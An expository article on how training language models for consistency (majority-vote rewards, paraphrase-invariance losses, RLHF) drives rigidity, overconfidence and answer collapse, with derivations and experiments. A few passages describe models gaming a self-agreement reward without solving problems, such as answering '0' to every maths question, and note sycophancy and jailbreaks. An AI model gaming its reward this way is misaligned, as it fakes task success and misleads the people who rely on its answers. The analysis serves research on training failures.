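# How training language models for consistency can make them rigid and uniform

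## Consistency, calibration and diversity in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The user sees one continuation sampled from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can shift the probabilities themselves. Developers can train a model to vary less by rewarding agreement between its repeated answers, between its answers to reworded questions, or between its answers and the ones that human raters usually prefer. Some of the variation that this training removes is error, but the rest may reflect real uncertainty, a question with many good answers, or new information that should change the answer. A model that loses this useful variation gives uniform answers or is slow to revise them.

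A medical case shows why users want consistent answers. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, by asking in two ways whether a chest X-ray showed fluid around the lungs. The model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" with a probability above 99.9 percent, but leaned toward no on "Is pleural fluid present?", giving yes a probability of about 35 percent. How often the answer flipped depended on the questions. It flipped for 0.16 percent of the pairs in their standard benchmark, compared with 14.6 percent in the set of 158 yes-or-no questions on which they tested a remedy.

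Users cannot avoid inconsistency by learning the right phrasing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared prompt templates across four models and found that a single template is rarely the best for every example. On average, 54 percent of the variability came from the interaction between the template and the example. Inconsistency can also reduce trust. In the think-aloud study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant trusted ChatGPT less because it did not answer simple questions consistently.

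For other requests, the same consistency is a defect. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and drew 50 answers from each. When they plotted the 1,250 answers by similarity of meaning, two clusters stood out, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Any one of the river metaphors is a valid answer, but a writer who asks for ten ideas and gets ten river metaphors has only one idea to work with. Other tasks explicitly require variation. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, study prompts that ask for random draws from a stated distribution, where giving the same output every time is wrong.

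### Policy, entropy and calibration

The probability distribution over answers that a model gives for a prompt is its policy, written π(y|x) for answer y and prompt x. Entropy measures how spread out the policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), summed over all answers y.

The entropy of a policy's answers is zero when one answer has all the probability. It is 0.88 bits when the policy puts 70 percent on one answer and 30 percent on another. For that second policy, sample agreement, the chance that two draws give the same answer, is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent.

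Suppose a rewording of the question yields the same 70 and 30 percent. The two distributions match exactly, which is all that paraphrase invariance requires. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes the ideal as a model that generalizes perfectly and so draws its answers from one distribution whatever the wording. But two answers, one drawn from each prompt, will still differ 42 percent of the time. Training the distributions to be equal (distribution matching) is therefore a different aim from training the draws to be equal, and only the second favors putting all the probability on one answer.

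A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with probability p are right about a fraction p of the time. For example, it is right on about 80 percent of the questions where its confidence is 80 percent. For free text, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by sampling many answers to one question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group.

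They also explain why a base model, which is trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, tends to be calibrated. If it were right on only 60 percent of the questions where its confidence was 70 percent, it could reduce its training loss by lowering that confidence, and long training should make such an easy improvement. Only part of this argument has a full proof. Their experiments support it for base models that answer directly, but calibration failed after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and when models reasoned step by step.

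A reward for agreement can undo calibration while seeming to improve the model. Suppose a model answers a set of two-answer questions, giving its favorite answer to each 70 percent of the time, and the favorite is right for 70 percent of the questions. A single draw is then right 58 percent of the time. If training moves all the probability to the favorite, single draws are right 70 percent of the time, though the model has learned nothing about the questions. But its confidence is now 100 percent, and someone who samples ten answers to see how confident the model was in the first will get the same answer ten times.

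Rigidity and drift are two faults in how a model changes its answers, and a model can have both. Rigidity is changing a belief or behavior less than new evidence or a new instruction warrants. Rigidity about beliefs is usually called dogmatism. Drift is changing a belief or behavior because of something that should not matter, such as wording or a user's unsupported opinion. If a model gives a claim a 50 percent probability and then reads a test result that is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, its probability should rise to 80 percent. A model that only goes up to 55 percent is being rigid. If it goes up to 80 percent because the user wrote "I'm pretty sure it's true", that is drift in most settings.

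### Two kinds of collapse

"Collapse" covers at least two conditions that entropy alone cannot tell apart. In within-prompt collapse, nearly all the probability for a given prompt falls on one answer. In input-insensitive collapse, the model gives the same answer, or the same spread of answers, to different questions. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate them with a standard identity of information theory. With X for the prompt and Z for the text that the model produces,

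H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

The left side is the total variety of the output. H(Z|X) is the variety that remains once the prompt is fixed, and I(X;Z), the mutual information, is how much the output reveals about which prompt produced it. Imagine X-rays of which half show fluid. A perfect reader's answers carry one bit of variety, all of it mutual information. A coin toss also carries one bit, none of it about the X-ray. Four combinations are possible:

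| | Output depends on the prompt | Output ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers per prompt | Different metaphors for time and for grief, and several of each | One stock of phrases, dealt out at random whatever the request |
| One answer per prompt | The correct sum for each arithmetic problem | "Yes" to every question about every X-ray |

The arithmetic case is within-prompt collapse, which is desirable there. Input-insensitive collapse is much harder to defend, and it is easy to miss when the model still gives several answers to each prompt. Wang and colleagues call this version template collapse and found it in the reasoning text of models being trained as agents, which act over several steps. Entropy stayed stable while the reasoning turned into boilerplate that would have fitted any input. In their explanation, the reward gives little direction when all the attempts at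 a problem earn similar rewards. The terms that hold a model near its starting point or keep its entropy up then dominate, and these act alike on every prompt.

To detect this collapse, researchers check whether a piece of reasoning is more probable under its own prompt than under any other prompt in the batch. With 64 prompts, a fully collapsed model passes 1.56 percent of the time. A measure of this kind had a moderate correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, while entropy measures had slightly negative correlations.

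"Model collapse" usually means something different from the two collapses in the table. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline of generative models as developers train each generation on more and more output from earlier ones. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in error to the disappearance of rare data. They argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that developers discard all real data after each round, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously. The collapses in the table can happen to one model in one training run rather than over successive generations, although a model that learns from its own answers is in a similar loop on a smaller scale.

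### Three ways of training for agreement

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself requires no answer key. In a common form, the majority-vote reward, the training program samples a group of answers to one problem and rewards those that match the most frequent answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies this reward to problems without labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes related rewards that use no vote and reward certainty directly, for instance low entropy or next-word probabilities far from uniform. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) expresses most of these rewards in one formula and finds that they all sharpen the model's existing distribution. With enough samples, the majority vote almost surely picks the answer that was already the most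 probable, whether or not it is correct.

Paraphrase-invariance losses compare the answers to two related prompts. Sadanandan and Behzadan use the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p and p′ are the answer distributions for the two wordings:

½ [ D(p‖p′) + D(p′‖p) ].

D measures how far one distribution is from another, and the sum is zero only when the two are equal. Other methods train on many phrasings of each instruction, or make the model's internal representations of those phrasings more similar.

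In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) extend consistency training from reworded prompts to prompts with added cues. They record the model's answer to a clean prompt, add a distracting cue such as "I like answer A", and fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer anyway. A variant trains the model to match its internal activations on the clean prompt instead of its words. Because the targets come from the current model, they do not go out of date, but they include its mistakes. If the model answers the clean prompt wrongly, it learns to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present.

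Preference training starts from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, usually limits how far the trained model moves from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither method requires samples to agree, but like the other two, both apply a single standard. They combine the choices of raters who disagree into one score, so the answer most raters like becomes more likely and answers that only some like become less likely.

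The first two kinds were used earlier in semi-supervised learning, which trains classifiers on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Bachman and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a realistic distortion of an input should leave the prediction about the same. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes a form of this "consistency regularization" that adds the squared distance between two such predictions to the ordinary classification loss. Pseudo-labeling treats the model's own top guess as the label. *Matching Distributions via Optimal Transport for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) cites Lee (2013), among others, for this method.

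In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) combined the two. Their method uses the model to predict the class of a lightly altered image and, if the predicted probability is at least 95 percent, trains the model to predict the same class for a heavily distorted copy. With 250 labels, it reached 94.93 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They note that hard labels of this kind push predictions toward low entropy.

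That did little harm with pictures, because each picture had one right class and the loss still included some true labels. A majority-vote reward on unlabeled problems uses no true labels, and an open-ended prompt also has no single right answer. Even with pictures, there was a known risk that *CLS* (2022) calls confirmation bias, in which errors in a model's own labels limit how well it can do by learning from them.

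### A general consistency objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, put many of these methods into one form. Take a set of related prompts x₁, …, xₙ and draw an answer yᵢ to each. A function φ scores how well the answers fit together; in the simplest case it is 0 if they are consistent and −1 if not. Training then maximizes

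L(θ) + λ E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is an ordinary training objective, E is the average over sampled answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

The right choice of φ depends on how the prompts are related. Under invariance, the output should stay the same when the input changes: f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is the change. This applies when a prompt is paraphrased, and also when the user's apparent beliefs change, since a model that shifts its answers to agree with the user is sycophantic. Under equivariance, the output should change in a set way: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the corresponding change in the output. If a developer teaches a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, the model should also start to label as false the statement that the Meiji era fell in the country's feudal period. Equivariance also applies to users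 with different values, who should get different answers where their principles differ.

Drift is thus a failure of invariance and rigidity a failure of equivariance, and much depends on who decides which changes to a prompt should alter the answer. Irpan and colleagues use the sentence "A math expert usually answers (B)", placed before a question about 2 + 2, as an example of a cue to ignore. The sentence deserves no weight there, but before a question that the model cannot solve, an expert's usual answer is evidence. A model that has learned to disregard such sentences everywhere will be rigid.

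Pres and colleagues argue for such training because the usual objectives score each answer separately, and some faults show only when answers are compared. A sycophantic reply can look sensible until someone compares it with the reply to a user with the opposite opinion. Developers can often check consistency without knowing the truth, which matters when they are running short of new text to train on. Pres and colleagues expect the training to make models more predictable and easier to audit, and they consider that worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses.

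They also concede that some solutions satisfy φ but are useless, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. To prevent this, they suggest keeping an ordinary objective, such as helpfulness, in the training or limiting how far the model moves from where it began. They do not want perfect consistency, and they call it an open empirical question when such training produces robustness and when it produces "harmful rigidity". One difficulty with the formula is that φ scores sampled answers, so a plain test of equality penalizes the model that splits its answers 70/30 on both wordings, even though its two distributions are identical.

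### When variation is an error

Whether a difference between answers should count as a fault depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks by four aims. When the aim is factual correctness, variation is an error, so a model should name the same capital of France in every sample. When the aim is usefulness to the user, as in brainstorming, variation is mostly what the user wants. When the aim is fair representation of society, uniform answers erase minorities and cultures outside the dominant one. When the aim is safety, uniformity is again the goal, because a refusal doesn't protect anyone if users can get around it by rewording the request.

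A single prompt can call for both consistency and diversity. Dhingra gives the example "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Answers should give the same dosages and drug interactions every time but cover a wide range of treatments. Whether answers count as consistent or diverse also depends on the level of description, since two programs can differ in every line and compute the same result.

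Training affects behavior across these boundaries because it changes the whole model. Dhingra finds most pairs of aims in tension. For example, alignment for safety can narrow creative writing, and leaving out a patient's age or race to avoid stereotypes can make a diagnosis worse. The framework identifies such conflicts but, as Dhingra acknowledges, does not resolve them.

The argument is least convincing on factual questions, where it classifies overconfidence as too much variation. A model that gives the same wrong date a hundred times is overconfident but shows no variation. When a calibrated model is unsure of an answer, its sampled answers differ, and a user who sees them differ knows to look the answer up.

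## Derivations: what rewards for agreement push a model toward

Suppose a chest X-ray is ambiguous, and 60 percent of patients with X-rays like it have fluid around the lungs. A model receives the image with two wordings of the question, and each time it answers yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.4. No model could do better from the image alone, and the wording doesn't affect its probabilities. Consistency training should leave this model unchanged, but some objectives would change it.

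Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, however a question is phrased. Two sampled answers then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. A reward for agreement between samples would change the model's distribution, because the model can raise the chance of agreement only by concentrating its probability. That chance reaches 1 when a single answer has all the probability. A distribution-matching loss, such as the symmetric KL divergence or the Jensen–Shannon divergence (which measures how far two distributions lie from their average), would leave the model unchanged, because the distributions already match across phrasings and the loss is zero.

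The table also includes log loss, which depends on the correct answer. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one.

| Probability of yes under the two wordings | Sample agreement | Symmetric KL | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.67 |
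| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 2.77 |

Moving from 0.6 to 0.99 almost doubles sample agreement but nearly triples the log loss, because the model now gives the right answer a probability of only 1 percent for the 40 percent of patients without fluid. Sample agreement is just as high in the bottom row, where the model is nearly certain of the less likely answer. The KL divergence is zero in three of the four rows and for any constant output. A model that answers yes to every question about every X-ray therefore gets a perfect score, and one medical model did end up answering "Yes" to everything.

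A short identity shows how the two objectives are related. Let p and q be the answer distributions for the two wordings. The chance that one draw from each gives the same answer is

Σ pᵢqᵢ = ½ (Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²) − ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The last term is a matching loss, the squared distance between the distributions. The other two terms reward each distribution for being concentrated. A developer who compares sampled answers across paraphrases is therefore training the model both to match its distributions and to concentrate them. Once the distributions match, training only pushes them to concentrate.

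This overconfidence can also make a model rigid. Suppose a second test gives a result that is four times as likely without fluid as with it. By Bayes' rule, a 60 percent probability of fluid falls to 27 percent, which changes the favored answer, but a 99 percent probability falls only to 96 percent. The overconfident model gives the test its full weight but still moves far less than the evidence warrants, because the image never justified its starting point. This example assumes that training on the question alone shifts the model's answers in the same way when the prompt also includes the test result. Whether it does depends on how the network generalizes, which can't be determined from a calculation on one prompt.

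### Copying a model's own answers

Training a model on its own answers does not necessarily sharpen it. Suppose a frozen copy π answers the question many times, and a developer trains another copy, π_θ, to make those answers as probable as possible. If the developer keeps every answer, the expected loss is

−Σ π(y|x) log π_θ(y|x) = H(π) + D(π‖π_θ).

The entropy H(π) does not depend on the copy in training, and the divergence D is smallest when the two distributions are equal. So in expectation, the new copy learns to say yes 60 percent of the time, like the old one.

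The result depends on the source staying frozen. If each copy supplies the answers for the next, chance errors accumulate. A copy that exactly reproduces the frequencies in N sampled answers has an expected sample agreement of S + (1 − S)/N, where S is the agreement of its source. With 100 answers per round, the expected agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.525 after one round and to 0.82 after a hundred. These errors are not biased toward either answer, so the model can end up favoring either one.

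Selecting among the answers sharpens the model much faster, and toward the answer it already favors. If the developer keeps only the most probable answer, every training example is a yes. If the developer instead draws five answers and keeps the majority, yes wins 68 percent of the votes. A model trained to copy the winners then says yes 68 percent of the time, and a second round raises this to 81 percent. How answers are chosen also matters for the recorded answers in Irpan and colleagues' consistency training. Random draws preserve the model's uncertainty about clean prompts, whereas keeping only the top answers removes it.

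In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the term sharpening for any process that tilts a base model toward responses with a high self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. In their main case, the self-reward is the log probability that the base model gives to the whole response. One method they analyze draws N responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest self-reward. In the X-ray example with N = 5, this method selects yes unless all five draws are no, so yes makes up 99 percent of the training data.

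They also analyze reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If r is the self-reward, the exact optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp( r(y|x)/β ).

When r is the log probability under the base model, the right side becomes π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β. In the X-ray example, the probability of "yes" is 69 percent at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 0.1. The KL penalty limits the sharpening, but the most probable answer still gains probability at every β.

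Sharpening can nevertheless be useful. Huang and colleagues accept that a model cannot create information by training on itself, but argue that it may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. It is easy to compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable one is intractable in the worst case. Sharpening does part of that search once, during training, so that users need not repeat it. It improves accuracy if the responses the model is most certain of also tend to be the best.

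For mathematics, there is evidence that they do. When Huang and colleagues sampled solutions to problems in the MATH dataset from the model Phi3.5-Mini, the correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than the incorrect ones. They also tested seven models on six tasks by drawing 50 responses and keeping the most probable, which often worked better than choosing the most probable next word at each step. The X-ray example is different because the model already reports everything the image supports, so sharpening can only make the report less accurate.

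### The feedback loop under an agreement reward

Huang and colleagues compute the self-reward from a fixed base model, but an agreement reward usually comes from the model being trained, so it changes as the model changes. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes this feedback on a single question. In its simplified setup, every possible answer has its own adjustable score, and training follows the average gradient in very small steps.

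An answer's reward is the chance pᵢ that an independent draw would match it. The average reward over the model's answers is S = Σ pᵢ², the sample agreement, so answer i does better than average by pᵢ − S. With natural policy gradient, a training rule that measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities, the probabilities follow

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (pᵢ − S).

If the answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then S is 0.38, and the advantages are +0.12 for A, −0.08 for B and −0.18 for C. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives changes of +0.06, −0.024 and −0.036, so after one step of unit length the probabilities are 0.56, 0.276 and 0.164. S is now 0.417 and A's advantage is 0.143, so A's next gain is larger. Ordinary policy gradient changes the probabilities by different amounts, but A is still the only answer that gains.

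A runner-up can gain for a while if it is close behind. Starting from 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, S is 0.408, and both A and B are above it. But the equation also implies

d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A − p_B,

so A's lead over B widens from the start. The largest probability is never smaller than S, which means that p_A never falls. The gap between A and B therefore cannot shrink, their ratio grows without limit, and A ends up with all the probability. Nothing in the equation refers to which answer is correct.

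Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the corresponding result for the majority-vote reward. Assuming a separate score for each answer and a small KL penalty, training raises the probability of the initially most probable answer to 1. If this answer is wrong, the model has learned to collect the reward without solving the problem. They prove that the log probability of this answer keeps rising and cannot exceed zero, and conclude that its limit is zero. That does not follow, because a rising sequence can level off below its bound. The gap is easy to close, since the increase in their formula is zero only when the answer already has probability 1.

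The proof also assumes that the most probable answer wins every vote, but it can lose in small groups. In the X-ray example, "no" wins 32 percent of the time when five answers are drawn. These losses slow the collapse. Hwang and Hwang accounted for them by summing over every possible outcome in groups of 16, and the leading answer still gained on average when nothing opposed it.

Zhang and colleagues mention a cruder way for a model to earn the reward, by answering "0" to every mathematics problem and so matching the majority answer every time. The equations for a single question predict this only if "0" is already the leading answer to that question. A real network can get there because it uses the same weights for every question, so learning to give an answer to one question makes that answer more probable for others.

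### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers try to prevent collapse with exploration, a counterweight added to training so that probability does not pile up on one answer. The simplest form that Hwang and Hwang analyze is smoothing, a pull toward equal probabilities for all n possible answers. Its strength is a coefficient c:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (pᵢ − S) + c (1/n − pᵢ).

Suppose all n answers are almost equally probable, but one has a small excess probability ε. The agreement reward increases this excess at a rate of ε/n and smoothing reduces it at a rate of cε, so the uniform policy is stable only if c is greater than 1/n. If c is less than 1/n, almost every starting policy ends with one dominant answer, which is the one that was most probable at the start.

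There is also a coefficient above which no answer can stay ahead. Let the leading answer have probability M while the others share the rest equally. The push from the reward and the pull from smoothing balance when

c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M).

The product M(1 − M) is largest at M = ½, so the two cannot balance if c exceeds n/(4(n − 1)). Above this upper boundary, every policy ends up uniform. Between the boundaries both outcomes are stable, and the starting point decides. For ten answers the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278, and the formula gives these outcomes for a policy with one leading answer:

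| Smoothing coefficient | Final policy |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | The initial leader has 95 percent |
| 0.2 | Uniform if the leader starts below 24 percent; otherwise the leader has 76 percent |
| 0.3 | Uniform from every start |

Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training. A coefficient just above 0.1 is enough while the ten answers are nearly equally likely, but once one answer has half the probability, the coefficient must exceed 0.278 to bring that probability back down.

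These boundaries depend on the reward and the group size. For agreement within groups of 16 samples, they shift slightly, to 0.0875 and 0.2431. With the majority-vote reward and the same group size, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766 for policies with one leading answer and all others equally likely. A coefficient of 0.3 would therefore undo any collapse under the agreement reward but fail to prevent it under the majority-vote reward. In groups of 64, the majority-vote boundaries rise to 0.623 and 1.29, presumably because the majority in a larger group is more likely to match the leading answer when its lead is slight.

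Smoothing does not restore calibration either. With two answers, both boundaries are at ½, and the balance condition becomes c = 2M(1 − M). A coefficient of 0.48 would hold the X-ray model at exactly 60 percent yes, but it would also move every other two-answer question to 60/40, including those on which the model was rightly 95 percent sure. The coefficient determines how concentrated the final answers are, and the model's original confidence affects only which answer is ahead.

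In this analysis, raising the sampling temperature does not work as exploration. A temperature τ divides every answer score by τ before the scores become probabilities, so a higher temperature flattens the distribution at that moment. But if training uses the same temperature, the divided scores follow the same path as before, and only their speed can change. In 64 simulations at temperatures from 0.6 to 2, 62 runs collapsed onto the same answer. In one comparison, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the time to reach near-certainty at normal temperature from 950 steps to 100.

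Changing the learning rate doesn't help prevent collapse if smoothing is part of the loss, because the learning rate then scales both the push toward collapse and the smoothing that counters it. Hwang and Hwang checked this on a small network that chose among 256 ordered actions. The smoothing coefficient needed to prevent collapse varied by a factor of at most 1.09 across learning rates up to tenfold apart. When they applied the smoothing as a separate step after each update, the required strength rose in proportion to the learning rate.

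### A bonus for rare answers

An open-ended question has no fixed list of n answers to smooth over. One alternative is to give a bonus to answers that are rare within the sampled group. If N of the G samples give the same answer, each of those samples receives a bonus of −b log(N/G), where b is a coefficient.

Near collapse, the only groups that still teach the model anything usually contain G − 1 samples of the leading answer and one sample of another. With the majority-vote reward and the bonus added together, a sample of the leading answer receives 1 + b log(G/(G − 1)), and the odd sample receives b log G. The odd sample does better if b log(G − 1) is greater than 1. The threshold for the bonus is therefore

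b = 1/log(G − 1),

which is 0.514 for groups of eight and 0.241 for groups of 64.

The threshold depends on when the algorithm adds the bonus. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If the reward already includes the bonus, the division rescales both together and cannot change which sample did better. If the algorithm adds the bonus after the division, only the majority-vote reward is magnified. In a group of eight with one odd sample, the standard deviation of that reward is √7/8, or about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples the pull toward the majority. The bonus then needs a coefficient of 1.554 instead of 0.514.

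That figure applies to a model that has almost collapsed. In groups of eight to 64, keeping a spread-out policy from collapsing takes a slightly smaller coefficient, 2.3 to 2.7 times the original threshold for free-form answers and 2.8 to 3.2 times for ten options. Releasing a collapsed policy takes 3.0 times the original threshold in groups of eight and 8.1 times in groups of 64. If a developer adds the bonus after the division, a coefficient that keeps new runs diverse can therefore be too small to restore diversity in a model that has already collapsed.

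A KL penalty in the loss also bypasses GRPO's division, so its effective strength changes as the policy concentrates. It pulls the policy toward the reference model, whereas smoothing pulls it toward the uniform distribution. TTRL sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001. In a rough comparison, Hwang and Hwang found this far below what smoothing would need to prevent collapse under majority voting. An entropy bonus does count as exploration and has its own boundaries, but its strength also depends on whether it is added before or after the division.

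### Tests on language models

The predictions closely matched the results on multiple-choice questions. Hwang and Hwang had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, which let them compute the answer probabilities exactly. In four runs with the agreement reward, they slowly increased the smoothing on a collapsed model, and its answers spread out again at the predicted 0.2431 or within one evaluation of it. With majority voting and the rare-answer bonus, every run that began with a spread-out policy collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none collapsed at about 1.2 times the threshold.

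Their test on free-form answers used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 128 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. They used the answer key to select problems so that the model's most common answer before training was wrong for half of them. They then trained the model for 200 steps with the majority-vote reward, drawing eight solutions per problem. They counted a problem as collapsed once a single answer made up at least 95 percent of the samples that contained an answer.

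In six runs without the bonus, 66 to 79 percent of the eligible problems collapsed. Eligible problems exclude those on which the model was nearly unanimous at the start or too often gave no answer. The predicted threshold for a bonus added before GRPO's division is 0.514. With a bonus of 0.6 added at that point, at most 2 percent of the problems had collapsed at the end. With the same bonus added after the division, 62 to 77 percent collapsed. In further runs, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, consistent with the theory's prediction of 1.375 for a bonus added after the division.

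Preventing collapse with the bonus raised pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct, from 0.561 to 0.710. But it lowered pass@1, the chance that a single sample was correct, from 0.481 to 0.365. The untrained model's pass@1 was 0.354, so collapse brought a sizable gain for a user who takes one answer, and preventing it removed nearly all of that gain.

The gain does not require new mathematical ability. The most common initial answer was right for half the problems, so a model that always gave that answer would score about 0.5, close to the collapsed model's 0.481. Majority voting did not become more accurate on these problems during training.

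The untrained model was the best of the three for someone who can check several answers. Hwang and Hwang used a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, to choose among 32 samples per problem. The chosen answer was correct for 60.3 percent of problems with the untrained model, 56.9 percent after training with the bonus, and 52.6 percent after training without it. The bonus reduced the damage from training on these problems, but training still wasn't worthwhile for this use.

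The main limit of analyzing each question separately is that the equations describe how one question's answers become concentrated, but not how the answer to one question spreads to others. They therefore cannot describe input-insensitive collapse, which occurred when the multiple-choice questions shared one set of trainable weights and most of them collapsed onto the same letter.

The mathematics test is also narrow. It covers one family of small models, 128 selected problems and groups of eight samples, and it does not compare the bonus with any other remedy. The training differed from the original TTRL in learning rate, the lack of a KL penalty and the treatment of samples without a final answer. The last difference matters because TTRL's own code gives these samples a reward of zero and includes them in the group's statistics. Under ordinary policy gradient, a steady share of such samples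 can keep a collapsed policy stable however large the bonus is. In two of the runs, the model also stopped giving answers in the required format. The thresholds are therefore a guide to what to try in a full-scale system, but they still need to be tested there.

### Why a wrong majority survives

Exploration that treats all answers alike cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. Suppose a wrong answer A starts out more probable than the right answer B, and the training rule would work the same way if their labels were swapped. For B to overtake A, their probabilities would first have to be equal. From then on, the rule would treat the two identically, so they would stay equal. The equations can also be run backward in time, so A and B must have been equal at the start too, which contradicts A's initial lead.

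An entropy bonus, the rare-answer bonus and smoothing toward the uniform policy all apply the same rule to every answer, with or without GRPO's division. They can keep B among the samples and limit A's lead, but A stays ahead. This argument assumes average gradients on a single question. In real training, chance differences between samples and weights shared across questions can reorder the answers. Some of the collapsed multiple-choice questions did switch to a different letter, but nothing in the reward favors switching to the correct one.

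Correcting a wrong majority answer requires a signal that distinguishes answers by something other than how often they appear. A label does this, and so does a verifier that can reject an answer most samples agree on. The verifier works only if the group of samples includes a right answer. Exploration can help produce one, although it cannot choose between answers.

Zhang and colleagues look for such a signal in the model's own reasoning, and reward solutions whose intermediate steps already point to the final answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, about 82 percent of the intermediate steps in correct responses pointed to the response's own answer, compared with 24 percent in incorrect ones. In their tests, training on this reward brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 68.2 percent on MATH-500, barely above the 67.8 percent for majority voting. The reward can favor a minority answer that the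 model reaches by steadier reasoning. But the signal still comes from the model, so it offers little protection against a mistake the model makes confidently from the first step.

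## Derivations: why preference training narrows a model's answers

Preference training has no explicit reward for agreement, but it can still turn a slight preference among raters into near-unanimity in the model. The cause lies in the objective that RLHF maximizes. For a prompt x it is

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where y is an answer sampled from π, r is the reward model's score, and the reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. To find the best policy, take the candidate

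π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence of any policy π from this candidate is

D(π‖π*) = D(π‖π_ref) − E[ r(x,y) ]/β + log Z,

and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that RLHF is better understood as matching a target distribution than as maximizing a reward. Huang and colleagues' formula for sharpening has the same form, but its reward comes from the model itself.

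Suppose the reference model splits its answers 60/40 and the first answer has a reward 0.2 higher than the second. The optimum multiplies the odds of 1.5 to 1 by exp(0.2/β):

| β | Probability of the first answer | Chance that ten draws include the second |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 99 percent |
| 1 | 0.65 | 99 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 58 percent |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 11 percent |
| 0.01 | above 0.99999999 | 1 in 73 million |

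A gap of 0.2 is small. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap equals the log odds that a rater prefers the first answer, so 0.2 means that 55 percent of comparisons favor it. In these terms the optimum is

final odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, the raters' odds of 1.22 to 1 are raised to the tenth power. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests that the reference model can be read as the prior and the reward as evidence. On that reading, β = 0.1 counts the raters' slight preference as if ten independent observations had all shown it. The model reproduces the raters' 55/45 split only if β = 1 and the reference model has no preference of its own. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and proposes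 a different regularizer that would match the raters' preferences.

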